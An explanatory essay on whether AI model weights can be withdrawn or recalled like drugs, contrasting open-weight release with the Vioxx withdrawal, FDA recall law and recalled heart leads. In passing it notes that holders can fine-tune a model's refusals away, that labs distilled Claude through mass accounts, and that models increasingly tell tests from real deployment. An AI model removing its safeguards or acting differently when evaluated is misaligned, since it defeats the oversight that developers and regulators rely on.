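# Recall and market withdrawal once AI model weights have been copied

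## The question and the terms it needs

A drug company that learns its product is injuring people can stop shipping it, and pharmacies can return their remaining stock. A developer that publishes the file containing a trained AI model can delete the file from its own website, but other people's copies remain and keep working.

Withdrawal means ending further supply of a product. A recall retrieves, corrects or disables units that people already have. Medicine relies on both when a harm comes to light late, as when Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004. Whether an AI model can be withdrawn or recalled depends on who holds it. If neither is possible once strangers have copies, whoever decides on the release gets one chance to decide well and must rely on the evidence available beforehand, whereas a drug can be withdrawn or recalled in response to later evidence. The question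 is how far that reasoning holds.

### Model weights and who holds them

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. Training feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when its output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

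Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, usually called "the weights." Anyone who has the file can run the model with standard software and enough hardware. Nearly all the expense is in making the file, and copying it costs almost nothing.

A hosted model runs on machines its provider controls. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. Anthropic's Claude models are hosted. Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don’t need a pause on research*, called for an immediate "product recall" of models such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which were also hosted. Their owners could have met her demand by switching off their servers.

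An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify; DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. People often call such models open source, though most developers don't release the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models closed to all outsiders to models released with data and code and without restrictions. The important step for withdrawal is the one at which the weights leave the provider's machines.

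Weights can also leak, which means they get out without the developer's consent, through theft or unauthorised sharing. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They were still concerned, because research they cite indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and some of the remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

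Anyone who has the weights can change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000, not counting the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to read X-rays better, and someone else might use the same technique to make a model answer requests it used to refuse.

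That matters because refusals are one of the main safeguards, the measures developers take against harmful use. Developers train a model to decline requests such as help with a weapon, and the results of this training are stored in the weights. A copy therefore includes the refusals, but its new holder can fine-tune them away. Providers of hosted models also filter requests and answers, monitor accounts and ban users, but these safeguards run on the provider's machines and aren't copied with the weights. A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it.

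### How a medicine reaches the market and stays there

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for the system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts elsewhere apply to new drugs. The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step, up to and including sale. Other kinds of regulation have only one of these parts. A law can require tests but leave the decision to the firm, or it can block market entry on grounds unrelated to testing. In approval regulation, the two parts strengthen each other. The regulator can set the terms of the tests because it can refuse approval, and the firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than the firm's own.

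Drug testing starts with animals and moves to people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, generally in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The firm then submits a large dossier of results and manufacturing data, and the regulator decides whether to approve the drug. Most drugs that enter human testing fail. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that the trials take years partly because patients differ in age, genetics, other illnesses and earlier treatment, so a drug that looks good on a screen may work only in a narrow group or have a dangerous side effect.

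Even a good trial can miss a rare injury. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 3,000 patients contains no such case is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. The same drug would seriously harm about 100 of a million users. So regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. They order further studies (Phase IV trials), collect reports of adverse events from firms and others, and search databases for signs of harm. If they find harm, they can change the label or remove the drug from the market. Carpenter and Ezell write that removal makes the original approval "reversible at least in fact".

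Monitoring of drugs after approval is patchy. According to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell, firms owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. But regulators can remove a drug without perfect surveillance, and in the United States they had that power before they could refuse to approve one. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines already on sale and take them off the market, but not veto new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. For about three decades, American drug regulation worked mainly by pulling products that had already gone wrong. A regulator of AI models, by contrast, could in principle refuse a release but could not reverse it once the weights were published.

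### Three things people call irreversible

Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible because copies of the weights stay available after the developer stops supplying them. Questions about withdrawal concern this sense of "irreversible", which is easy to confuse with two others.

One of these is dependence. People build their work or lives around a product, and ending supply would strand them. Information Matters' *Ship it then apologize* (2026) uses "reversibility" in this sense when it asks developers to build AI tools that they can turn off without abandoning those who rely on them. Dependence can make a hosted model hard to give up even though its provider can shut it down. Advance notice and substitutes reduce dependence, but they don't remove copied weights from other people's disks.

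The other is injury. Taking a drug off the market does not heal the patients it has already harmed. Carpenter and Ezell warn of something like this when they say that the most severe AI risks, if they occurred, might create conditions that are hard to escape. Such an injury would be permanent whether it came from a hosted model, a published one or something other than AI.

The entrepreneur and author Faisal Hoque runs two of the senses together in Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*, published in March 2026. He writes of a released model that "once it is in the wild, it stays in the wild", which is a point about copies. Later he writes that, unlike with a defective product, "you cannot issue a recall once the damage is done". But recalling a defective product doesn't undo damage either. It prevents further cases, which nobody can do for copied weights by calling them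 back. Permanent availability matters chiefly because the weights remain a source of further injuries after people have recognised the danger.

### The argument

Most public comparisons between AI and drugs have been about approval. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like regime for AI. In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that future models should be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The order President Trump signed the next month sought only voluntary review. It gave the government up to 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet*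 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill of December 2026, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before any advanced model is released.

Hoque's article covers what happens afterwards and identifies three differences between drugs and AI. First, a new drug costs $1.1 billion on average to bring to market, by a 2020 estimate he cites, so regulators have few firms to watch, while people can adapt capable models on consumer hardware. Second, someone must manufacture and ship a drug, while weights cross borders as data. Third, drug trials take years, while Anthropic shipped two major Claude releases within ten weeks. He adds that even hosting protects a model imperfectly. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese laboratories used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another.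 The laboratories obtained some of Claude's abilities this way, even though its weights stayed on Anthropic's machines.

Fast Company's headline is about recall, but Hoque's conclusion is broader: drug-style governance is the wrong framework for AI altogether, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit it better. The impossibility of recall can also support a narrower conclusion, one that keeps the drug model and shifts the load within it:

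1. Some harms appear only after wide use.
2. Medicine handles these largely by withdrawal.
3. Nobody can withdraw weights that others have copied.
4. Where withdrawal is impossible, those who decide on a release must establish more beforehand.
5. Holding a model back would keep its abilities out of circulation.

So we must rely more on pre-release judgment for model weights than for drugs. Pre-release judgment is the decision about whether to release a model, and in what form, based on the evidence available beforehand.

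The claim about late harms is well supported for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs or what risks it poses in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment. This evidence also complicates the conclusion, because if tests before release are poor guides, requiring more of them may produce paperwork and little knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell consider this one of the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, because drug regulators work with large samples and well-understood dangers such as liver damage, to which they can attach probabilities, while no comparable indicators exist for catastrophic harm from AI. The argument therefore depends most on advance evidence, which is weak in this field. That might be a reason to test better, to release less, or to doubt that the burden can rest on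 advance evidence at all.

Some developers already reason from the third premise to the fourth. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since 2019 to run more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model as it retires hosted ones. The delay left OpenAI free to release the weights or withhold them, and it released them in August.

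A few weeks' delay does little harm, but the premise sets no limit on how much more a developer must establish. Open weights let researchers and firms with little money study a model and adapt it, for instance to a minority language, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Every month of extra testing postpones those benefits. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects heavy-handed approval before release, calling the FDA's process deeply flawed and a bad fit for such a fast-moving technology.

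The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook because it is nearly always true of drugs. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails to reach the market sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it and put it to other uses. An unreleased model, however, could be stolen, or another laboratory could develop a similar one. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, holding one back delays access only until the rival publishes, and the case for a stricter decision depends on how valuable that delay is.

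## How a drug is taken off the market, and what Vioxx showed

### What the legal terms mean

American drug law gives "recall" and "withdrawal" meanings that differ from everyday use. eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the US food and drug regulations, defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers illegal and would otherwise act against, for instance by seizing it. A firm can carry out a recall without getting any of the product back, because correction can mean repairing the product, relabelling it, destroying it where it is, or monitoring the patients who have it.

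A market withdrawal involves the same acts as a recall, but the product violates the law only in a minor way or not at all. The regulation gives routine stock rotation as an example. The two terms distinguish products by their legal standing, and neither determines whether sales will continue. Merck took Vioxx off the market because of new evidence about its risks, not because the tablets violated a rule. Under the regulation's wording, that looks like a market withdrawal, the same category as stock rotation. When doctors and journalists speak of the withdrawal of Vioxx, they mean that Merck stopped supplying it.

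The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. A Class I product has a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death. A Class II product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or has only a remote chance of causing serious harm. A Class III product is unlikely to cause harm. The class also affects how far down the supply chain a drug recall goes. According to FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry*, Class I recalls generally reach consumers, Class II recalls stop at retailers and Class III recalls stop at wholesalers. In Class II and III recalls, patients can usually keep taking the medicine they have, and the agency warns that stopping a recalled medicine is sometimes more harmful than continuing it.

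A recall often concerns a few bad batches of a good drug, and it doesn't end the firm's permission to sell the drug. The FDA ends that permission by withdrawing its approval. Section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to do this if experience shows that a drug is unsafe when people use it as the label directs. The FDA must first give the firm notice and the chance of a hearing. If the hazard is imminent, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

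Regulators can also use supply control, which keeps a drug on sale but limits who handles it. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. The strictest allow only certified doctors to prescribe a drug and only certified pharmacies to dispense it. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, is sold under such a strategy, and patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before each new supply.

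European law uses "withdrawal" and "recall" in closer to their ordinary senses. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code on medicines for human use, requires national authorities to suspend, revoke or change a drug's authorisation if they judge that it is harmful, that it doesn't work, or that its risks outweigh its benefits. On much the same grounds, member states must prohibit supply and have the drug withdrawn from the market, though they can limit the measure to particular batches and, in exceptional cases, let patients already on the drug keep receiving it for a time. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, a withdrawal is meant to stop units in the supply chain from going any further, and a recall is meant to bring back units that users already have.

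### Who can order a recall

Drug companies carry out most American drug recalls voluntarily. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) says that the agency has no authority to order the recall of a human drug, but that it can pursue seizure of the goods or a court injunction if a firm keeps selling a defective one. Congress has since allowed the FDA to order recalls of controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people misuse them.

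Calling these recalls "voluntary" therefore needs some qualification. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* instructs staff to try informal discussion first and to keep formal recall requests for urgent situations. When the agency does make a formal request, it generally has enough evidence to support a seizure or an injunction. A firm that agrees to a recall often does so because the alternative would be more painful. According to Mettler's *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America*, the agency says it prefers voluntary recalls because manufacturers and distributors know their products and processes and can respond faster.

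The power to compel varies by product:

| Product | When the FDA can order a recall |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | A reasonable probability of serious injury or death |
| Biological products, such as vaccines | A batch or other quantity presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health |
| Controlled substances | A reasonable probability of serious injury or death |
| Human cells and tissue for transplant | Contamination, or manufacturing faults that could spread disease |
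| Other drugs | Never; it can request a recall or pursue seizure or an injunction |

Since 2018, *Title 21* of the U.S. Code has set out a recall procedure for controlled substances. The government offers the firm a consultation, then orders manufacturers, importers, distributors and pharmacists to stop distribution immediately. The firm can have an informal hearing within ten days. After that, the government cancels the order, continues it, or extends it to a recall. It cannot order a recall if withdrawing the drug would endanger health more than leaving it in use. Mandatory device recalls begin similarly, with an order to stop distribution and notify users. For biological products, the U.S. Code requires officials to order a recall immediately once they find an imminent or substantial hazard.

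Congress may extend the 2018 procedure. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, which Representative Dexter introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026, would replace "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the statute. The House referred it to committee. The FDA could not have ordered a recall of Vioxx in 2004, because Vioxx was neither a controlled substance nor a biological product. Without a change of this kind, the agency still could not order the recall of a similar drug. It could have started proceedings to withdraw Vioxx's approval, but Merck took the drug off the market first.

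### Why trials before approval miss some harms

Statisticians who know how rare an injury is can work out how likely a trial is to miss it. They can also estimate how dangerous a drug might still be when a trial has found no harm.

Suppose the true rate of some injury is p and n patients take the drug. The chance that none of them suffers the injury is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5%:

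(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". If nobody in a trial of n patients suffers the injury, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level.

If an injury does not occur in a trial of 3,000 patients, the upper limit on its rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer that injury. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would require a trial of about 30,000 patients with no cases.

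The rule is also optimistic because trial patients often differ from the people who later take the drug, and often take it for less time. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 study of British patient data, notes that some reactions appear only when larger and more varied populations use a drug for long periods. According to the study, about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious effects missed before approval.

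The rule also doesn't help with an injury that is common anyway. One case is enough to raise suspicion if a drug turns someone's skin blue, but people around 60 have heart attacks whether or not they take a drug, so only a comparison between the two groups can show that it raises the rate. Reports from doctors and patients after approval are weak here too. Reporting systems are poor at picking up delayed harms and common conditions, according to the same British study, which cites an estimate that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Vioxx was a case of this sort, since a doctor whose elderly arthritis patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame the painkiller.

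### Vioxx on the market, 1999 to 2004

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller mainly for arthritis. Older drugs of its type, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach because COX-1 helps maintain the stomach's lining. Rofecoxib blocked COX-2 and largely spared COX-1, so Merck hoped it would relieve pain as well as the older drugs and cause fewer ulcers and bleeds.

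There was also reason to worry about the heart. The older drugs block COX-1, which helps platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, to clump together, so they have some effect against clotting that rofecoxib lacked. COX-2 helps make prostacyclin, which hinders clotting. A drug that reduced prostacyclin without affecting platelets might therefore make clots more likely.

The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. By then Merck was already enrolling patients in a large trial, VIGOR, to show that the drug was easier on the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in November 2000 in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. They randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, at 301 centres in 22 countries, to take either 50 mg of rofecoxib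 (Vioxx) once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. Half the patients were followed for nine months or more.

The trial's main result favored Merck's drug, rofecoxib. Patients taking it had 2.1 serious stomach or upper-gut problems per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for patients taking naproxen. (One patient-year is one person followed for a year.) The two drugs worked about equally well against arthritis.

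Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Bombardier and colleagues reported this as a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7), which means heart attacks were about five times as common on rofecoxib. The rate of death from cardiovascular causes was 0.2% in both groups.

### The dispute over naproxen

The trial had no placebo group, so these figures could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does, and rofecoxib had no effect. As Drazen (2005) wrote in a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, chance was a third possibility, and the biological case against the drug was not yet strong. The VIGOR paper favoured the explanation that naproxen was protective.

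If naproxen's protective effect explained the whole difference in heart attacks in VIGOR, the relative risk of 0.2 would mean that it prevented four heart attacks in five. Aspirin prevents about a third of non-fatal heart attacks in people at high risk, so naproxen would have had to be more than twice as effective, which made this hard to believe as the full explanation. But the number of heart attacks was small and the confidence interval was wide. At the interval's upper end, 0.7, naproxen would have prevented only 30%, which is about what aspirin does. VIGOR alone therefore could not rule out that naproxen was protective and Vioxx did not cause heart attacks, and the company had a strong financial reason to prefer that explanation.

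Bombardier and colleagues offered a second reassurance. The trial had barred patients from taking aspirin, although about 4% of them should have been taking it because of their medical history, such as a previous heart attack or stroke. Those patients accounted for 38% of the heart attacks. Among the rest, the difference in heart attacks between the two drugs was not statistically significant. But in December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern because the article had left out three further heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. Bombardier and colleagues replied that these had occurred after the cut-off date for counting heart attacks.

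*Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 reanalysis of the VIGOR trial, in which other researchers used unpublished figures from FDA reports and found a significant increase in serious clotting events on rofecoxib. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives a relative risk of 2.37 for all cardiovascular events in the trial, with a confidence interval of 1.39 to 4.06. This count included more events than heart attacks alone, so it was less affected by chance. But the trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, so the result could not show which drug was responsible for the difference.

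FDA staff wrote two reports on possible cardiovascular harm from Vioxx in February 2001. Outside scientists pressed the agency to require another safety trial, but it did not. In April 2002, it approved a new label that included the VIGOR heart attack results and advised caution in patients with a history of heart disease, but did not settle what had caused the heart attacks. Merck kept selling the drug, and doctors kept prescribing it.

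### The trial that settled it

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to see whether rofecoxib would stop bowel polyps, which can turn cancerous, from coming back after surgery. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported what the trial found about the heart. Studying polyps happened to make it easier to give patients a placebo for three years, because people who have had a polyp removed usually don't need a painkiller, unlike people with severe arthritis.

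The investigators enrolled 2,586 patients at 108 centres in 29 countries. They gave 1,287 of them 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, half the VIGOR dose, and gave the other 1,299 a placebo. After the VIGOR results, they changed the rules to let participants take low-dose aspirin. A committee that didn't know who was on the drug checked each suspected clotting event against definitions fixed in advance.

The trial confirmed cardiovascular events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Most of the difference came from heart attacks (21 against 9) and strokes. Ten patients died in each group. Because the comparison group took a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen on the heart could no longer explain the higher risk with rofecoxib.

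The numbers also show how hard such a harm is to find. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of events needed:

d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)²

Here RR is the relative risk, 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a relative risk of 1.92, d is about 74 events, and APPROVe had 72. At APPROVe's event rates, it takes about 6,500 patient-years to reach 74 events. A six-month trial with 3,000 patients provides 1,500 patient-years and would have produced about 17 events, far too few to distinguish a near-doubling of risk from chance.

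The trial was too small to show when the extra risk began, so it did not show that the first 18 months were safe. Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the risk became apparent only after 18 months, and many later accounts repeat this. That would mean no short trial, however large, could have found the problem. But they first noticed the pattern after the fact, and they supported it with a statistical test that they reported as giving P = 0.01. In 2006 the journal published a correction saying that the test gave P = 0.07, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rates of heart failure and related conditions had also diverged between the groups at about five months.

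The trial's outside safety board and its steering committee recommended stopping it about two months before the planned end. On 30 September 2004, Merck stopped the trial and announced it was withdrawing Vioxx worldwide. The drug had earned the company about $2.5 billion the year before.

### How much harm, and how early anyone could have known

More than 80 million people took Vioxx during its five years on sale, so even a modest extra risk meant many injuries. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues published the best-known American estimate in the *Lancet* in 2005. They compared 8,143 members of a large Californian health plan who had suffered serious coronary heart disease with similar members who had not. The odds of serious coronary heart disease were 1.59 times as high for people taking Vioxx as for those taking celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug, and 3.58 times as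 high at Vioxx doses above 25 mg. They then combined the relative risks from Merck's trials with ordinary rates of heart disease and the number of prescriptions, and estimated between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States.

The second step is easier to criticize because it applies results from trial volunteers to everyone with a prescription, including people who took the drug for a few weeks after an injury, and takes its background rates from other studies. The first step was also less certain at the doses most people took. For 25 mg or less, the odds ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.17, so the increase could have been due to chance. Later accounts have added confusion. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, for example, attributes to the same paper a figure of up to 120,000 events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

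The 2026 British study suggests that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra major cardiovascular events worldwide. This figure is 80 million users multiplied by the difference in APPROVe of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. But patients in APPROVe's rofecoxib group took the drug for an average of 2.4 years, and the calculation assumes that every user did the same. The true total was probably well below 1.3 million, though it is hard to doubt that it was large, since APPROVe implies about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year.

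Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in the *Lancet* in December 2004 that Merck or the FDA could have acted sooner. They pooled the rofecoxib trials cumulatively, in the order in which results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among about 20,700 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. By their analysis, the evidence was strong enough to act on almost four years before the withdrawal. However, VIGOR supplied a large share of the heart attacks, so the dispute over naproxen also applies to the pooled result. Bresalier and colleagues noted that other pooled trials had found no significant difference between rofecoxib and placebo, and that studies of ordinary patients had produced conflicting results.

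Both sides have a point, and they disagree about how much doubt should be enough to justify action. The evidence available in 2000 did not prove that rofecoxib was dangerous, but it was much further from showing that the drug was safe for the heart. If the FDA or Merck had required good evidence of safety, a placebo-controlled trial begun in 2001 might have settled the matter a year or two earlier. The choice of standard mattered because Merck kept supplying the drug while the question was open.

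Experts disagreed about whether the withdrawal should be permanent. *COX inhibitors and breast cancer* reports that an FDA advisory meeting in early 2005 voted unanimously that Vioxx and the two other COX-2 drugs sold in the United States raised cardiovascular risk. The advisers then voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting Vioxx back on sale. Merck had the choice to bring it back but never did. A company that withdraws a drug can keep the formula, the factory and the trial data while the evidence is reviewed again.

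### How the supply stopped

Merck told the FDA on 28 September 2004 that it would withdraw Vioxx, and told the public two days later. Stopping the drug then meant passing an instruction down a chain of businesses that were used to such instructions.

The manufacturer first stops making and shipping the drug, which cuts off new supply. It then writes to its direct customers, mostly wholesalers. Under the FDA's recall rules in the eCFR, the letter must identify the product, tell recipients to stop distributing and using what remains, explain what to do with it and, where appropriate, tell them to notify their own customers. Each wholesaler holds back its stock and writes to the pharmacies it has supplied. The FDA manual recommends enclosing a reply card on which each business should report how much it has left, even if it has none.

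Pharmacies take the drug off their shelves and return it, so patients can no longer get a new supply, even with a prescription. Doctors stop prescribing the drug and move patients to something else. The withdrawal is hardest to enforce with patients, who come last and may still have tablets at home. Merck advised them to stop taking Vioxx and talk to their doctors, and it offered refunds for unused tablets, but nobody could check people's homes, and some patients surely finished the tablets they had.

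In a formal recall, the firm also checks that recipients got its letters and acted on them. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes these checks, which come from rules that also cover drugs. Depending on the danger, the firm contacts all, 10%, or as few as 2% of the businesses and people that received the product, or none in the mildest cases. It reports its progress to the FDA, generally every two to four weeks. If the firm has gone out of business, the FDA can warn the recipients itself.

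### Why it worked

Merck still held the patent on Vioxx (rofecoxib), so no generic manufacturer was producing it, and Merck's decision to stop ended production worldwide. If twenty companies had been making the drug, the FDA or its foreign counterparts would have had to persuade or compel each of them to stop.

Patients also used the drug up. Someone taking Vioxx every day needed a new bottle about once a month, so their exposure ended soon after sales stopped, even if they hadn't heard the news or didn't believe it. This reduced exposure more than the returns did. Even if nobody had returned any tablets, most of the remaining supply would have been used within months or, at worst, have expired. Running a downloaded AI model, by contrast, does not use it up.

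Vioxx reached patients through a short supply chain of wholesalers and pharmacies. These businesses need a license to trade in prescription drugs, keep records of what they buy, and risk losing their livelihoods if they ignore a warning. The FDA advises firms to mark products with lot codes and to keep distribution records for longer than the product's shelf life, so that they can find what they have sold. Patients could not easily bypass the supply chain, because few of them knew enough chemistry to make the drug at home.

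There were also records of harm, though these were the weakest part. APPROVe produced a clear answer because its investigators knew who had taken the drug, counted events the same way in both groups and had an outside board reviewing the results. Merck controlled much of the other evidence. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that the published article on another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, omitted some of the deaths. The article's first author later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the first draft. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the data behind the drug's approval did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until about a year and a half after the drug went on sale. The means of stopping supply existed throughout those years, but the evidence needed to justify using them came late.

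After Merck withdrew Vioxx, nearly everyone stopped taking it within weeks. The withdrawal did not reverse the heart damage in people who had already had a heart attack. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

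## Medical products that cannot be taken back

Few drugs have left the market as quickly or as completely as Vioxx. Some stayed on sale for years after the first reports of harm, and others left the market in one country while pharmacies elsewhere kept selling them. Implants and gene therapies remain in patients' bodies even after the manufacturer stops supplying them. For all of these products, withdrawal is a weaker remedy for harms that emerge late than the Vioxx case suggests.

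### How well withdrawal works for ordinary drugs

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched a World Health Organization list of banned and restricted products, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books. They found 644 withdrawn products, then excluded herbal and over-the-counter products, products withdrawn for commercial reasons, and a few others. For the remaining 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, they looked up when each was launched, when the suspected reaction was first reported in a publication, and when the product was first withdrawn in any country.

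| Median interval (range for the middle half of products) | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

Merck withdrew Vioxx four years after the VIGOR trial's heart attack figures appeared in print, which is close to typical for a modern drug.

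The improvement since 1960 is probably smaller than the table suggests. The review covers withdrawals up to 2014, so it could include a drug launched in 2000 only if the drug was withdrawn within 14 years, while a drug launched in 1950 had 64 years to qualify. This makes the intervals for newer drugs look shorter. Even if the table is taken at face value, the intervals shortened mostly because the first reports came sooner. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time between first report and withdrawal among drugs launched after 1960. They did find that over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole set.

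Some delay is reasonable, because a first report may be one doctor's account of one patient, and regulators can't withdraw a drug each time they receive one. But they have often acted on little more than that. In 330 of the 462 cases (71%), the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports. It included a randomised trial or a systematic review in only 33.

Withdrawals also often cover only some countries. Only 43 of the products (9.3%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country. African countries withdrew 63 products between them and European countries 309. Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on where each drug had been approved. A drug sold in one country can be withdrawn only there, so the 9.3% figure understates how often a dangerous drug was withdrawn everywhere it was sold. But countries do treat the same drug differently. *Withdrawn medicines included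 in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* compares withdrawals with the lists of medicines that governments treat as priorities, and some of those lists included medicines that other countries had withdrawn.

Withdrawal is a last safeguard for ordinary drugs, but it usually happens late and one country at a time. Once a drug is withdrawn, exposure ends as patients run out of tablets.

### A heart lead that is often safer left in place

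An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin, monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes life-threatening. A thin insulated wire, called a lead, connects it to the heart through a vein. In October 2007 the manufacturer Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads because the conductors inside them were fracturing too often. By then doctors had implanted roughly 268,000 of them. A fractured lead may fail to carry a needed shock, or may produce electrical noise that triggers painful shocks while the heart is beating normally.

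Ending sales protected people who had not yet received a Sprint Fidelis lead. Removing the lead from those who already had one was dangerous, because scar tissue binds a lead to the vein and the heart, and a surgeon who pulls it out can tear either one. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, a review of leads under safety warnings, describes a study of Sprint Fidelis extractions in which 8.1% of patients had major complications and one died. At another centre, one patient died among 308 Sprint Fidelis extractions, and one among 121 extractions of another recalled lead, the Riata. The review also cautions that published results for lead extraction in general are often dominated by leads that had been in place for a much shorter time.

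The second centre's overall death rate was about 0.4%, so removing 1,000 leads at that rate would kill about four patients. Removal would save lives only if the leads would otherwise kill more than four of the 1,000, and the replacement leads carry risks of their own. Monitoring also strengthens the case for leaving a lead in place, because doctors can check it electronically and step in when it starts to fail. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* cites a 2023 expert statement that patients whose recalled leads still work need closer follow-up.

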